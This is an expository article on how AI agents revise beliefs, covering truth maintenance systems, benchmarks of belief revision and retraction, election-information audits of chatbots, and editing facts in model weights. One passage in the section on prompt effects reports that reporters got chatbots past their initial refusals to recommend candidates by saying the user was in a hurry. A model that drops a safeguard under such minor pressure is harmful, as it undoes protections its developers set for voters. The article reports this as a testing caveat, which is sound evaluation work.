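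- **Lexicographic revision** puts every world where the news is true above every world where it is false. Among the worlds with 12,000 euros, those with a May due date now rank higher, so the agent keeps the due date.

Both operators satisfy all four Darwiche-Pearl postulates, so the postulates alone do not settle what an agent remembers.

Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, works out which rankings an agent can reach through a sequence of revisions under each of ten operators. Natural revision, lexicographic revision and restrained revision, which is a compromise between the first two, can all build any ranking from complete ignorance and reverse any ranking. But they can never make two worlds equally believable once one ranks above the other, because they split groups of equally ranked worlds and never merge them. An agent that has ranked every world with 15,000 euros above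 every world with 12,000 can switch to 12,000, but no series of messages will leave it undecided between the two.

Four other operators, including severe revision, erase some old distinctions and can reach every ranking except complete ignorance. None of the ten can turn every ranking into every other. Liberatore notes that operators can compensate for each other's limits. For example, full meet revision, which discards all the old beliefs when new information conflicts with them, can rank worlds as equal where lexicographic revision cannot.

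Another test is whether an agent that keeps receiving true information eventually reaches the truth. Aravanis reviews work by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, who found that, under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision and conditioning can do this whenever any method can. Minimal revision, also called natural revision, cannot do so in general, which counts against always choosing the smallest possible change. Aravanis also shows that lexicographic revision, with a matching form of contraction, can describe the training of small neural networks with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs. This does not show that a language model revises its beliefs this way.

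### Doubtful news and impossible changes

KM update shares AGM's success postulate, which requires the agent to accept any new information, so under either theory a forged email announcing a new head of finance would redirect every large invoice. In credibility-limited revision, the agent revises as usual only if the news is in a set of sentences it is willing to accept, and otherwise keeps its old beliefs. In one version, screened revision, the agent rejects any news that conflicts with a set of core beliefs it will not give up.

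Rejecting a whole message can discard good information. Selective revision first replaces the news φ with a weaker sentence f(φ) that follows from it, then revises by that sentence: K∘φ = K∗f(φ). Given an email that reads "Ben is head of finance and his payments need no invoice", the agent could accept that Ben is head of finance and ignore the rest, although the claim about invoices is a reason to distrust the claim about his job. The logic doesn't specify C or f, so whoever builds the agent has to choose them.

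News of a change in the world can also be rejected because the change is impossible. The KM postulates assume that any consistent change can happen from any starting point, which is false after an irreversible event such as a death or the breaking of a vase. Fermé and colleagues therefore gave each world a limited set of worlds that it can credibly turn into. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) combines this limit with partial acceptance of the news.

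The agent considers three situations possible: the cup is on the table, full and intact; on the floor, empty and intact; or on the floor, empty and broken. A robot receives an instruction to put the cup on the table and fill it. A broken cup cannot hold anything and cannot become whole again. All four operators agree that an intact cup ends up full and on the table, but they treat the broken cup differently:

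| Operator | What happens to the broken-cup possibility | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KM update | The cup is on the table, full and still broken. | Physically impossible |
| Credibility-limited update | The agent drops this possibility. | The agent concludes that the cup is intact. |
| Consistent credibility-limited update | The cup stays on the floor, empty and broken. | The agent ignores that the robot could move it. |
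| Selective credibility-limited update | The cup is on the table, empty and broken. | The agent accepts the part that can happen. |

If the robot had reliably reported filling the cup, the agent could reasonably drop its belief that the cup is broken, since a broken cup cannot be full. Here the agent knows only what the robot was supposed to do, so it has no evidence that the cup is intact.

Aravanis and Koutras prove that the other three operators are special cases of theirs. Their operator is more flexible, but someone must specify which changes are possible from each world and which part of the news to keep when not all of it can happen. The office agent would need this information if it asked the payment system to reassign invoice 17 to Ben and pay it while the company's account was frozen. It should then record that the invoice is with Ben and still unpaid.

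## Recording reasons so that conclusions can be withdrawn

AGM revision and KM update change what an agent believes but don't record why it believes it. A separate note to send invoice 17 to Ana can therefore remain after the belief about her job is withdrawn. Truth maintenance, a method from the 1970s, stores a justification with each belief that lists the other beliefs it rests on. When a justification fails, the program can find every conclusion that depended on it.

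### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) set out the classic version. A separate program, the problem solver, does the reasoning and reports each inference to the truth maintenance system, which works out which conclusions currently stand. The truth maintenance system treats every sentence as a symbol and ignores its meaning, as de Kleer explains in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986).

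Each sentence has a node. The node is "in" if the agent believes the sentence and "out" if it does not. An agent whose node for a sentence is out does not necessarily think the sentence is false, because believing its negation requires another node with its own justification.

A justification consists of an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out. A node needs only one valid justification to be in. If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid and the node is a premise. The out-list allows beliefs that hold by default. For example, the office agent can believe that Ana is still head of finance as long as it has no reason to think her term has ended.

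This table gives a justification for each belief in the office example, with its label before and after the agent hears about Ben:

| Node | In-list | Out-list | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana was head of finance in February | Empty | Empty | In | In |
| The head of finance approves large invoices | Empty | Empty | In | In |
| Invoice 17 is for 12,000 euros | Empty | Empty | In | In |
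| The announcement about Ben was false | No justification | No justification | Out | Out |
| Ben took over on 1 March | Empty (added with the news) | The announcement was false | Out | In |
| Ana's term has ended | Ben took over | Empty | Out | In |
| Ana is head of finance | Ana was head in February | Ana's term has ended | In | Out |
| Ben is head of finance | Ben took over | Empty | Out | In |
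| Invoice 17 goes to Ana | Ana is head; the approval rule; the amount | Empty | In | Out |
| Invoice 17 goes to Ben | Ben is head; the approval rule; the amount | Empty | Out | In |

Doyle described the labelling procedure informally. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, turned it into exact algorithms, which run roughly as follows when a new justification arrives:

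1. The program stores the justification. If its node is already in, or the justification is not valid, no labels change.
2. Otherwise the program collects the node and its repercussions, meaning every node whose current label depends on it directly or through other nodes. It marks all of these "unknown".
3. It labels a node in if one of its justifications is now valid, and out if all of them have failed. Each label it settles may settle others.
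4. If some nodes are still unknown, it makes a provisional choice for one of them and follows the consequences. If the choice undermines a label that it has already assigned, it resets those nodes and tries again.

In the office example, the program responds to the news about Ben by marking six nodes as unknown, and it does not re-examine the other four. It first marks "Ben took over" as in, because the node on its out-list is out. That lets it mark "Ana's term has ended" and "Ben is head of finance" as in. It then marks Ana's current post as out, and the invoice goes to Ben instead of Ana. The February record is a premise, so it stays in.

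### Withdrawing a premise

Suppose the announcement about Ben turns out to be a hoax. Doyle's system has no command for deleting a justification, but the out-list has the same effect here. The problem solver adds "the announcement about Ben was false" as a premise, "Ben took over" goes out, and the same procedure restores the belief that Ana approves the invoice. The agent does not have to work this out again, because the system kept the old justification, which is now valid again.

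Beck points out that this workaround makes the network grow. To restore a justification withdrawn this way, the program has to add a copy of it with a new out-list node. Beck therefore adds a procedure that actually deletes justifications. The procedure changes no labels if the deleted justification was not the one currently supporting its node.

Circular reasons need more care. Suppose the agent has also inferred that Ana is head of finance from the fact that invoice 17 goes to her. Each belief is then on an in-list for the other, so after Ben's appointment they could keep each other in with no outside evidence. Doyle's system prevents this by requiring well-founded support, which means that the believed nodes can be ordered so that each rests only on in-list nodes that come before it. Marking both nodes unknown at the start helps to enforce this rule, because the old label of one can't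 then count as a reason for the other, and both go out.

Loops through out-lists cause different problems. If the agent believes that Ben is covering for Ana unless Carla is, and that Carla is covering unless Ben is, there are two acceptable labellings and the program picks one. A node whose only justification has the node itself on its out-list has no acceptable labelling. Beck shows that the algorithm can wrongly label such a node "in", and that it runs forever on some longer loops of this kind. Deciding whether a network has any acceptable labelling is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network.

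### Finding a culprit

The problem solver can also mark a node as a contradiction, which should never be in. If one does come in, the system starts dependency-directed backtracking, which follows the recorded reasons back from the contradiction to the assumptions behind it. An assumption here is a node whose current justification has something on its out-list, so it holds only by default. The system picks one assumption as the culprit and brings in a node from the culprit's out-list, which removes the culprit's support.

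For example, suppose that Ana approves everything from a certain printing firm unless that arrangement has ended, and that invoice 17 comes from this firm. When Ben takes over, "invoice 17 goes to Ana" stays in because it has this other justification. "Invoice 17 goes to Ben" comes in as well. If the problem solver has recorded that an invoice can't go to both, the contradiction comes in and backtracking finds two assumptions:

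- **The printing arrangement as culprit:** the program adds a justification for "the arrangement has ended", with "Ben took over" on its in-list. The invoice goes to Ben.
- **Ben's appointment as culprit:** the program adds a justification for "the announcement about Ben was false", with the printing arrangement on its in-list. The invoice goes to Ana, who is head of finance again.

The records narrow the search to two beliefs but don't show which one to withdraw. AGM leaves the same choice to an entrenchment ranking. Either way, the agent also acquires a belief without independent evidence, such as that the printing arrangement has ended. Beck notes that a labelling reached by backtracking may not be acceptable for the original network, without the justifications the program added.

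### Keeping several sets of assumptions at once

Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer found this too restrictive for diagnosing faults in electronic circuits, where a program has to compare several explanations that contradict each other. Doyle's system must relabel the network to move from one explanation to another, and it has no direct way to return to an earlier one.

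De Kleer's assumption-based system replaces in and out with a longer label. An environment is a set of assumptions, and a node's label lists the smallest consistent environments from which the node follows. In the office, treat the approval rule, the amount and the origin of the invoice as premises, and the other three claims as assumptions:

| Node | Label |
|---|---|
| Invoice 17 goes to Ana | {Ana still holds the post}, {the printing arrangement stands} |
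| Invoice 17 goes to Ben | {Ben took over} |

The two nodes contradict each other, so the system combines their environments and records two "nogoods", sets of assumptions that cannot hold together: {Ana still holds the post, Ben took over} and {the printing arrangement stands, Ben took over}. The agent can work out what follows if Ben took over and what follows if he didn't, and keep both sets of results without deciding which assumption is false. To test whether a conclusion holds under a consistent set of assumptions, the system checks whether that set contains one of the environments in the conclusion's label.

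When a new inference arrives, the system builds the label of the conclusion from the labels of its reasons. In de Kleer's example, x + y = 1 holds under {A, B} or {B, C, D}, and x = 1 holds under {A, C} or {D, E}. The set {A, B, E} is a nogood. The problem solver infers that y = 0, and the system joins each environment for the sum with each environment for x:

| Environments joined | Result | Kept? |
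|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {A, C} | {A, B, C} | Yes |
| {A, B} and {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | No, it contains the nogood {A, B, E} |
| {B, C, D} and {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | No, {A, B, C} is already enough |
| {B, C, D} and {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | Yes |

Circular reasons do no harm in this system. Two nodes that justify only each other both have empty labels. If one of them gains an environment from elsewhere, the environment passes to the other and back without adding anything.

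Withdrawing a justification is harder. De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption to any justification that may later fail, then declaring that assumption a nogood if it does. Deleting the justification itself may require removing an old nogood, and the system might then have to recompute every node's label.

The main difficulty is the number of environments, which can reach 2ⁿ with n assumptions. De Kleer argues that problems that force the system to consider them all are hard to construct, and that the method is practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because small nogoods rule out most combinations early. But labels can become very long without reaching that limit. Suppose a conclusion needs twenty facts, and the agent has each fact from both a directory and an email, either of which could be wrong. The conclusion then has 2²⁰ smallest environments, over a million, from only forty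 assumptions.

### A lower bound that lost its main support

Computer scientists faced a large version of this problem in October 2026. Many of their results had the form "if hypothesis H is true, no algorithm can solve this problem in less than a certain time". One of the main hypotheses was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables meets a list of conditions called clauses. According to SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a clause length at which no algorithm solves the problem in time 2^((1−ε)n), which means that trying all 2ⁿ choices is close to the best possible.

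The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI released an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n for every fixed clause length. The algorithm also refuted the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

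One result that depended on SETH concerns dominating sets. The problem is to decide whether a network of n points contains k points such that every other point is directly linked to at least one of them. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, recounts what happened to the lower bound for this problem. Pătraşcu and Williams proved in 2010 that an algorithm running in time O(n^(k−ε)), for any k of at least 3 and any ε > 0, would refute SETH. While SETH stood, this was a reason to believe that no such algorithm exists.

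The refutation removed that reason but did not produce a faster algorithm for dominating sets. Fortnow points out that the failure of the two hypotheses does not make their implications false. In Doyle's terms, the lower bound must go out unless it has another valid justification, but "a faster algorithm exists" does not come in.

There is another candidate. Fischer, Künnemann and Redzic observed that the same fast algorithm would also refute the k-OV conjecture, which is still open. This conjecture concerns k lists, each containing n strings of zeros and ones. The task is to pick one string from each list so that every position has a zero in at least one of them. The conjecture holds that no algorithm can beat trying all nᵏ combinations by a fixed power of n, even when the strings are fairly short. The reasons then look like this:

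| Belief | In-list | Out-list | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dominating-set bound | SETH; the 2010 proof | Empty | Fails |
| The dominating-set bound | The k-OV conjecture; the later proof | Empty | Valid if the conjecture is in |
| The k-OV conjecture | SETH; an earlier proof | Empty | Fails |
| The k-OV conjecture | Empty | Someone has found a much faster k-OV algorithm | Valid |

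Whether the agent can keep the dominating-set bound depends on the last row. SETH had also supported the k-OV conjecture, so without that row the bound's two seemingly separate reasons would have failed together. With the row, the agent can keep the conjecture by default, and therefore the bound. Chukhin reports that known algorithms for k-OV improve only slightly on exhaustive search and that nobody knows how to get a much faster one from the new satisfiability algorithms.

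This default is weak evidence. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from about two years earlier on two other popular conjectures. One held that no algorithm can decide whether three of n integers sum to zero in much less than n² time, and the other was a similar claim about shortest paths. Gasarch believed them mainly because many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, which he said was not mathematical evidence. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), solving the integer problem in time O(n^1.9992).

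Chukhin also proved a narrower result without relying on any hypothesis. Circuits with a fixed number of layers need at least n^(k−δ) gates to solve the dominating-set problem, for any δ > 0 and large enough n. This belief would remain even if SETH or k-OV were refuted, but the result does not rule out a fast algorithm of another kind.

Researchers can also supply a new reason after an old one fails. SETH had implied that no algorithm can compute edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another, in much less than n² steps. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) derives this limit for deterministic algorithms from a different hypothesis about satisfiability. The case for the limit now depends on that hypothesis, which is new and unproved.

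### Keeping reasons and keeping coherence

An AGM agent could instead keep believing the dominating-set bound after SETH is refuted, because the bound is consistent with "SETH is false". As long as the 2010 proof ranks above SETH, the entrenchment rule keeps the bound if and only if the bound also ranks above SETH. Whoever sets the ranking therefore has to decide in advance whether the bound deserves belief without SETH. AGM aims to give up as little as possible, which favours keeping the bound even if SETH was the only reason anyone had to believe it.

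Philosophers distinguish the foundations view of belief, in which a belief needs a reason that still holds, from the coherence view, in which a belief can stay until something conflicts with it.

Recording reasons keeps an agent from holding a conclusion after the evidence for it is gone, which is the mistake the office agent makes when it keeps sending invoices to Ana after she has left the post. It also avoids the problem that recovery caused in the Cleopatra example. If the agent has recorded the novel as its reason for believing that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, a later report that she had a child restores neither belief.

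But an agent that requires reasons can lose good beliefs when its records are incomplete. Suppose it learned the amount of invoice 17 from an email that someone later deleted. If it treats the deletion as the loss of its only reason, it stops believing the amount, whereas an AGM agent would keep the belief because nothing suggests the amount was wrong.

AGM's consistency postulate also covers every contradiction that follows from the agent's beliefs, whether or not anyone has flagged it, although only an ideal reasoner could find them all. A truth maintenance system processes sentences as symbols without interpreting them, so "Ben, and nobody else, is head of finance" and "Ana is head of finance" can both be in until the problem solver records that they clash. AGM's extensionality postulate requires equivalent sentences to have the same effect. In a truth maintenance system, "Ana runs finance"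 and "Ana is head of finance" are separate nodes unless the problem solver identifies them as equivalent, so one can go out while the other stays in.

The two approaches can be combined. Almeida and Casals see truth maintenance as a forerunner of belief bases and kernel contraction, which also track dependencies between beliefs. In the office example, recorded reasons would show which beliefs Ben's appointment affects, and an entrenchment ranking could determine which to keep when his appointment and the printing arrangement clash. A model's weights contain no list of reasons that a program could follow, but an agent's memory store could hold one.

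## Testing what a model believes and how it revises

Developers can't read a list of beliefs off a model's weights, so they mostly have to ask the model questions. They should ask the same questions before and after any change, because the first round shows which errors were already there. It makes sense to look for outdated facts first, then check whether the model's answers agree with each other, and only then give it news and see how its answers change. It is hard to judge how well a model revises a belief it never held consistently.

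### Finding stale facts

The basic audit is to ask a model about facts that change over time and compare its answers with a current record. DyKnow (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) took its correct answers from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers update, so that the answer key would not become outdated.

Each question needs a date, so that the answer "Ana" counts as right for February and wrong for March. The scorer also has to distinguish answers that used to be true from answers that were never true.

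*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) separates outdated answers about US election rules from other wrong answers. The researchers first wrote full reference answers from the websites of state and local election authorities. They counted a model's answer as outdated if it presented dates from a past election, or a law that had since changed, as current. In June 2026 they asked each of six models 150 questions in English covering ten states, with web search available. Of the answers, 6% were outdated, another 6% were wrong in some other way, and 16% were incomplete or unclear. Old information affected 20% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers, the highest share of any model. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete.

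These rates are probably higher than a national sample would give, since the researchers chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed. They also asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

A larger audit in October covered seven chatbots and AI search products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated in about one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The figures combine outdated answers with other errors, so they don't show how many errors came from stale beliefs.

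McQue (2026) covered the test for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the story, including Anthropic's objection. The testers had sent some questions through Anthropic's programming interface, where the company said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit behind the test, replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the interface with those on the web and found them similar.

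Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because the system prompts it writes for its own apps do not apply to its API. The testers answered the objection directly, but their comparison was internal, so it is hard for outsiders to evaluate. The June audit is open to the same objection, because it reached five of its six models through APIs.

Both audits tested whole products, so an outdated answer could come from the weights, from a web page or from a failure to search. A tester can narrow this down by asking each question with search turned off and again with it turned on, and recording whether a search took place:

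| Search off | Search on | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The weights are out of date, and the search makes up for it. |
| Wrong | Wrong, and no search ran | The weights are out of date, and the model did not look for news. |
| Wrong | Wrong, although a search ran | The search found an old page, or the model kept to its old belief. |
| Right | Wrong | An old or mistaken page overrode a current belief. |

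Developers can separately test whether a model searches the web when it should. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic describes checking whether election questions triggered a web search. For the US midterms, it used more than 200 prompts, each in three variations. A search can still return an old page, so this check can't replace an audit of the answers.

With search off, the same kind of question can also show what date the weights reflect. Suppose four other posts in the company changed hands on 10 October, 5 December, 20 January and 15 February, and the agent names the new holders of the first two posts but the old holders of the last two. Its knowledge of staffing seems to end between 5 December and 20 January, although its developer trained it on records up to the end of February. One likely reason is that a recent appointment appears in few training documents, while the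 previous holder's name appears in many.

Real results are rarely this tidy, so a tester needs to ask many questions about each period and look for the date when accuracy drops, as LLMLagBench does. The tester should repeat this for each subject that matters, because the date may differ between subjects.

### Checking whether the answers agree

An agent could pass the audit by naming Ben and still send his invoices to Ana. Coherence tests catch this by comparing the agent's answers with each other, so they don't need a record of the true facts.

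Suppose a tester asks the office agent, after a change to its weights, how probable it considers each of the following claims:

| Claim | Agent's answer | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|
| A: Ben is head of finance. | 0.90 | |
| The finance chief is Ben. | 0.60 | 0.90, as this is A in other words |
| Ben is not head of finance. | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| B: The head of finance approves invoices above 10,000 euros. | 0.95 | |
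| A and B are both true. | 0.93 | Between 0.85 and 0.90 |
| C: Invoice 17 is for more than 10,000 euros. | 0.98 | |
| Ben approves invoice 17. | 0.40 | At least 0.83 |

The agent fails all four tests. The probabilities it gives two wordings of the same claim differ by 0.30, and those it gives A and not-A sum to 1.15 instead of 1.

The agent gives A a probability of 0.90 and B a probability of 0.95, so to be consistent, its probability for "A and B" must be between 0.85 and 0.90. It can't exceed 0.90 because two claims can't be true together more often than either is true alone. It can't be below 0.85 because the chance that at least one claim is false is at most 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

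The same reasoning applies to the last row, where "Ben approves invoice 17" follows from A, B and C together. The chance that at least one of them is false is at most 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17, so the agent should assign the conclusion a probability of at least 0.83. Its answer of 0.40 matters most to the company, because it suggests that the agent has updated its belief about Ben's job but not about who approves the invoice.

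A tester can measure a model's degree of belief by asking it to state a probability, by reading how likely it is to produce "yes" as its next word, or by repeating the question and counting the answers. These methods can give different results, so the tester should at least use one method throughout. Hase and colleagues list the choice between stated uncertainty and next-word probabilities among the open problems in editing a model's degrees of belief.

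Each question should also go into a separate conversation. Otherwise the model can see its earlier answers and make the new one match them. Each question also needs repeats, because a model's estimate for the same claim can vary between conversations. A gap of 0.03, like the one for "A and B" above, could easily be noise.

A belief should hold across wordings, and translating a question is a demanding test of whether it does. When de la Fuente and colleagues put their election questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, and the share that was outdated or inaccurate rose from 12% to 18%, though the election rules were the same in both languages. The models could search the web, so the Spanish questions may have led them to different pages. If the differences came from the weights instead, they would be evidence against the models believing the rules.

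A model can pass a coherence test and still hold false beliefs. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.95 to "Ana is head of finance" and 0.05 to its negation is coherent, but it is out of date if someone else now has the job. An agent that answers 0.5 to everything also passes the negation test. Testers therefore need the audit of facts as well.

An agent's actions may also fail to match its stated probabilities. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) treats incoherent beliefs and inconsistent actions as separate faults. To check for this mismatch in the office, the tester could give the agent a trial invoice to process and see whose name it enters on the approval form.

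### Revising beliefs within a conversation

The third check is to put new information in the context and ask the model what it now concludes. This doesn't change the weights, so it tests how the model reasons about new information separately from any method of changing what it has stored.

*Belief Revision* introduced an early test of how models revise their beliefs, the Belief-R dataset, in 2024. Each item starts with two premises, such as "if she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library" and "she has an essay to finish". The model should conclude that she will study late. A third premise then either casts doubt on this conclusion ("if the library stays open, she will study late in the library") or gives another possible reason for it ("if she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library"). Across about 30 models, those that were better at changing their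 conclusions when they should were often worse at keeping them when they should. The models tested are now old, but later tests still include both kinds of case, because a model that always revises its conclusion would otherwise score well.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) applies the formal theory more directly. Its 2,400 synthetic scenarios test six conditions for a single revision and the Darwiche-Pearl postulates for several revisions in a row. Five of the conditions are the AGM postulates of success, consistency, inclusion, vacuity and extensionality. The sixth, preservation, requires a model to keep beliefs unrelated to the new information.

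All seven models in the study accepted new information and avoided contradictions at high rates. They did much worse at keeping the change small, and systematically violated inclusion and preservation. An office agent told that Ana does not approve invoice 17 would violate inclusion if it concluded that she had left the company, because nothing it knows implies that. It would violate preservation if it became unsure which firm had sent the invoice.

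Models did worse when they had to revise their beliefs repeatedly. They held on to information that a later message had retracted, and they dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Models trained to reason at length handled single revisions better than standard chat models, but they got worse faster as revisions accumulated. The two reasoning models that the study names, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from January 2025 and are far behind current models. The results are therefore better evidence of which errors to test for than of how often current models make them.

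Some of the errors under repeated revision may also be reasonable behaviour. Suppose a message gives an invoice's amount and due date, and someone later corrects the amount. A model that keeps the due date violates the second Darwiche-Pearl postulate, but an accounts department would probably want the date kept.

AGM-Bench treats belief as all or nothing, while other tests measure degrees of belief. One of these, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), tracks what a model believes over several turns of a conversation as evidence builds up.

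### Withdrawing one of several reasons

Losing a reason for a belief is different from learning that the belief is false. Suppose invoice 17 goes to Ana both because she is head of finance and because she has an arrangement with the printing firm. If the arrangement ends, the invoice should still go to her as head of finance. Doyle's truth maintenance system handles such cases automatically.

Language models often fail to revise their answers correctly when a statement is withdrawn. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open-weight models with between 4 and 32 billion weights. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. For example, candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. The model correctly answers B. The researchers then withdraw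 the statement that B has priority and ask again. The answer should still be B, who has the highest score. In a matching version, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

The researchers ran the same two-stage test on bAbI, which involves keeping track of a changing situation, and on two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and ProofWriter. The models either answered directly or wrote a short piece of reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ten models:

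| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay, direct | Answer should stay, with reasoning | Answer should change, direct | Answer should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

All the models started with the right answer on the candidate task. When that answer should have stayed the same, models answering directly kept it less than half the time. They scored 93.1% when the answer should have changed, but a model that dropped any answer whose support was questioned would also score high on those cases. Qwen3-14B came close to doing this, scoring 100% when the answer should have changed and 17.1% when it should have stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, scored 96.8%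 and 91.1% respectively, so size alone does not explain the failures.

The written reasoning shows one way the mistake happens. After a candidate lost its priority, the model sometimes dropped it from the comparison and chose between the other two, as though "B no longer has priority" meant "B is no longer eligible".

Telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stay the same. Training on examples of the task raised it by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But models trained only on choosing candidates gained just 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks. They may have learned to do well on one type of question without learning to reassess evidence in general.

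All ten models are small by current standards, so the strongest systems may do better. The test is easy to reuse. A developer can withdraw one of two good reasons for a conclusion, then both, and check that the agent gives up the conclusion only when both are withdrawn.

### Effects of the prompt

All these tests infer beliefs from answers, but an answer may depend as much on the prompt as on what the model believes. NPR's reporters saw this when they asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for. All five declined at first, so a test that stopped after the first question would have recorded only refusals. The reporters got around most of the refusals by adding that the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, four of the five chatbots listed candidates for at least some of the voters the reporters played.

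When a tester writes "B has priority" in a conversation, the model may treat the statement like a rule in a game, without coming to believe anything about the world. The high success rates in AGM-Bench could therefore partly reflect instruction-following.

Testers can reduce these effects by varying the wording, the system prompt and the apparent source of the news, and by including tasks that never mention the belief under test. For example, an agent might name Ben in a questionnaire but put Ana's name on a payment form, and the questionnaire alone would not reveal the inconsistency. Tests of belief depth also challenge the model directly, and tests of agents' memory check whether an agent detects that an old note is out of date.

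### Deciding which answers are correct

A test of revision also needs correct answers to score against, and these are hard to write for ordinary facts. In an example from Hase and colleagues, learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change how likely one thinks it is to be venomous, but few people could say by how much. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, several new addresses would be plausible, with little reason to prefer one. Some claims are too vague to score at all, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", which earlier studies of model editing used.

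Even questions that seem logical can have disputable answer keys. In Belief-R, the premise about the library staying open is supposed to make the model less sure that the student will study late. In classical logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion, so it still follows that she will. The key depends on reading the new premise as "she can study there only if the library stays open". That reading is sensible, and the researchers had several people judge what each new premise meant and went with the majority. But the question asks what "necessarily" follows, so a model that reasons strictly would be marked wrong.

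One solution is to build a small artificial world where a program can work out every answer. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) does this with puzzles about discovering rules and diagnosing circuits. The possible beliefs come from a fixed list, and the program checks the model's beliefs after every turn. The failures it identifies include changing a belief unnecessarily and failing to change one when needed. Hase and colleagues use another artificial world to compare edited models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The answer keys for these worlds are exact, but a model that does well in them may still do badly with real news.

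For real facts, a tester can score only the questions that have a definite answer. After the message "Ben took over from Ana on 1 March", the office agent should send invoice 17 to Ben and still give its amount as 12,000 euros. Both answers are easy to mark. The message leaves open whether Ana still works for the company, so the tester could accept any answer that admits the uncertainty and mark the agent down only if it states as fact that she has left or stayed.

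## Editing a single fact in the weights

If an audit shows that the office agent still names Ana as head of finance, the most direct repair is to change the weights that produce her name. Knowledge-editing researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. Here the outdated fact is (the head of finance, is, Ana), and an edit replaces Ana with Ben. Most methods take only a prompt, such as "The head of finance is", and the answer the model should give.

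This leaves out much of what the company knows. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit request names no source and comes with no evidence or conversation to help interpret it. A plain triple also has no date, so unless someone writes a date into the prompt, the edit treats Ben's appointment as a correction instead of a change in the world.

### Where a model recalls a fact

The best-known methods first locate the weights that matter for a fact and then change them. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) still describes this as a major approach. An early example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They located facts by running a model three times on the same prompt:

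1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
2. The researchers add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one internal state to its value from the first run, then measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

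### Deriving ROME's change

Part of a feed-forward layer multiplies a list of numbers by a weight matrix, W. ROME treats this matrix as a memory. The input is a key, k, which identifies the subject, and the output, Wk, is a value, v, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. Let the columns of K be the keys already stored and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training produced the W that minimizes the total squared error between WK and V.

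The edit needs a new key, k∗, and a new value, v∗. To find k∗, the researchers average the layer's input over 50 short random texts that end in the subject. To find v∗, they search for an output that would make the model complete the prompt with "Ben". They penalize outputs that would also change how the model completes "The head of finance is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

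ROME then looks for a new matrix, W′, that keeps W′K as close as possible to V while meeting the condition W′k∗ = v∗ exactly. The solution takes five steps, where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns:

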